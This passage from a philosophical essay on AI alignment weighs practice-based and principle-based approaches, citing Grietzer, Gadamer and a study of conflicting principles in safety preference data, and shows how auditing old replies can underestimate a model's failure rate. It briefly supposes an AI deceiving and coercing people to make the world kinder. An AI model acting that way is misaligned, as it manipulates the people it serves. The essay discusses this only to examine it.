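The definition admits bad practices because it requires only that an action score highly by the network's own standards. In a blood feud, a well-executed revenge reliably provokes another, and both families become better judges of revenge. Flattery also leads to more flattery. These networks satisfy the definition as well as mathematics does. Grietzer could answer that a feud uses up the people and resources it depends on, and that virtues such as kindness are meant to apply in every practice and so would restrain it. The second answer is better, but it relies on kindness, so we need to know what makes kindness a better standard than vengefulness. Raz's warning that people can build elaborate practices around worthless things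 applies here.

Some good actions also have no future to promote. When the aunt sits with her dying friend for the last time, she does something excellent as a friend, and the friendship ends that night. Her visit may strengthen the practice of friendship in general, perhaps because her niece hears about it, but that seems a poor explanation of why the visit was good. An AI that valued the visit for this reason would have misunderstood her.

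A critic who cares about results will object that acting kindly doesn't always produce the most kindness. For example, a head teacher who has to expel a violent pupil may make the school kinder by doing something harsh. Under Grietzer's formula, she should look for the kindest way to do it, which is sensible, but in some cases no available action may be kind. The formula is most useful for preventing the opposite error, in which an AI deceives and coerces people to make the world kinder.

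It is also unclear how to train such an AI. Its standards would have to come from participants' judgements, and a system can learn to meet those standards without understanding their point, just as a robot with explicable plans can go where nurses expect it to without understanding why they expect it. Avigad's example shows that the relevant evidence may take a long time to arrive. The proposal also assumes that the capacity claim is false. If a machine could not grasp what makes a proof illuminating or a remark kind, nobody could teach it to promote either in the right way. An AI that did learn to reason like a participant might still lack standing in the practice, for the reasons Fenoglio gives.

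### Principles that conflict

Developers more often start from written principles. They may tell a model to be honest, helpful and harmless, and train it on judgements about which of two replies follows the principles better. A hermeneutic view of alignment, named after the theory of interpretation, holds that this leaves out the judgement needed to apply the principles. When principles conflict or are too broad to settle a case, or when the facts are unclear, someone has to decide what the principles require, and no further principle can fully settle that question. Gadamer used the judge who applies a statute to an unforeseen case as a model for all interpretation, because the judge works out part of what the statute means by applying it.

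Suppose the dying man asks whether he will live to see his daughter's wedding in the spring. Honesty is a reason to tell him that he almost certainly won't. Kindness might be a reason to say something gentler, though perhaps not if he is really asking whether the family should bring the wedding forward. A visitor who knew him would probably find out what he wanted to know before answering. She would be interpreting both honesty and kindness in light of his situation, and it would be odd to say she had simply obeyed one and overridden the other.

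Such cases are common in the data developers use. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), Maarten Buyl and colleagues examined pairs of replies from collections meant to teach models to be safe, and considered which reply each of a set of principles favoured. In a substantial portion of pairs, the principles conflicted or none of them favoured either reply. Whoever labelled those pairs had to use discretion, and no one could tell from the principles alone whether they had used it well. Models trained on the data developed their own ways of resolving conflicts, which did not always match how the labellers had resolved them.

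This makes models harder to check, because much of their judgement appears only in what they write once people are using them. For example, a model might answer bereaved people in either a brisk or a gentle style, and misjudge the situation in 30% of brisk replies and 2% of gentle ones. If an auditor uses old replies, of which 10% are brisk, the expected failure rate is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8%. If the model writes briskly 60% of the time, its real failure rate is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 2% = 18.8%. The auditor's estimate is too low, even if every reply was judged correctly, because the old replies include too few brisk ones.

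A machine may still be able to interpret principles. People need judgement to apply them too, and a model that asked the dying man what he wanted to know would be interpreting them well. But on the hermeneutic view, publishing a model's principles doesn't settle how it will behave. A hospital that used a model to write to bereaved families would learn more from having nurses read some of last week's letters, and asking the model to explain the ones they disliked, than from reading its principles.
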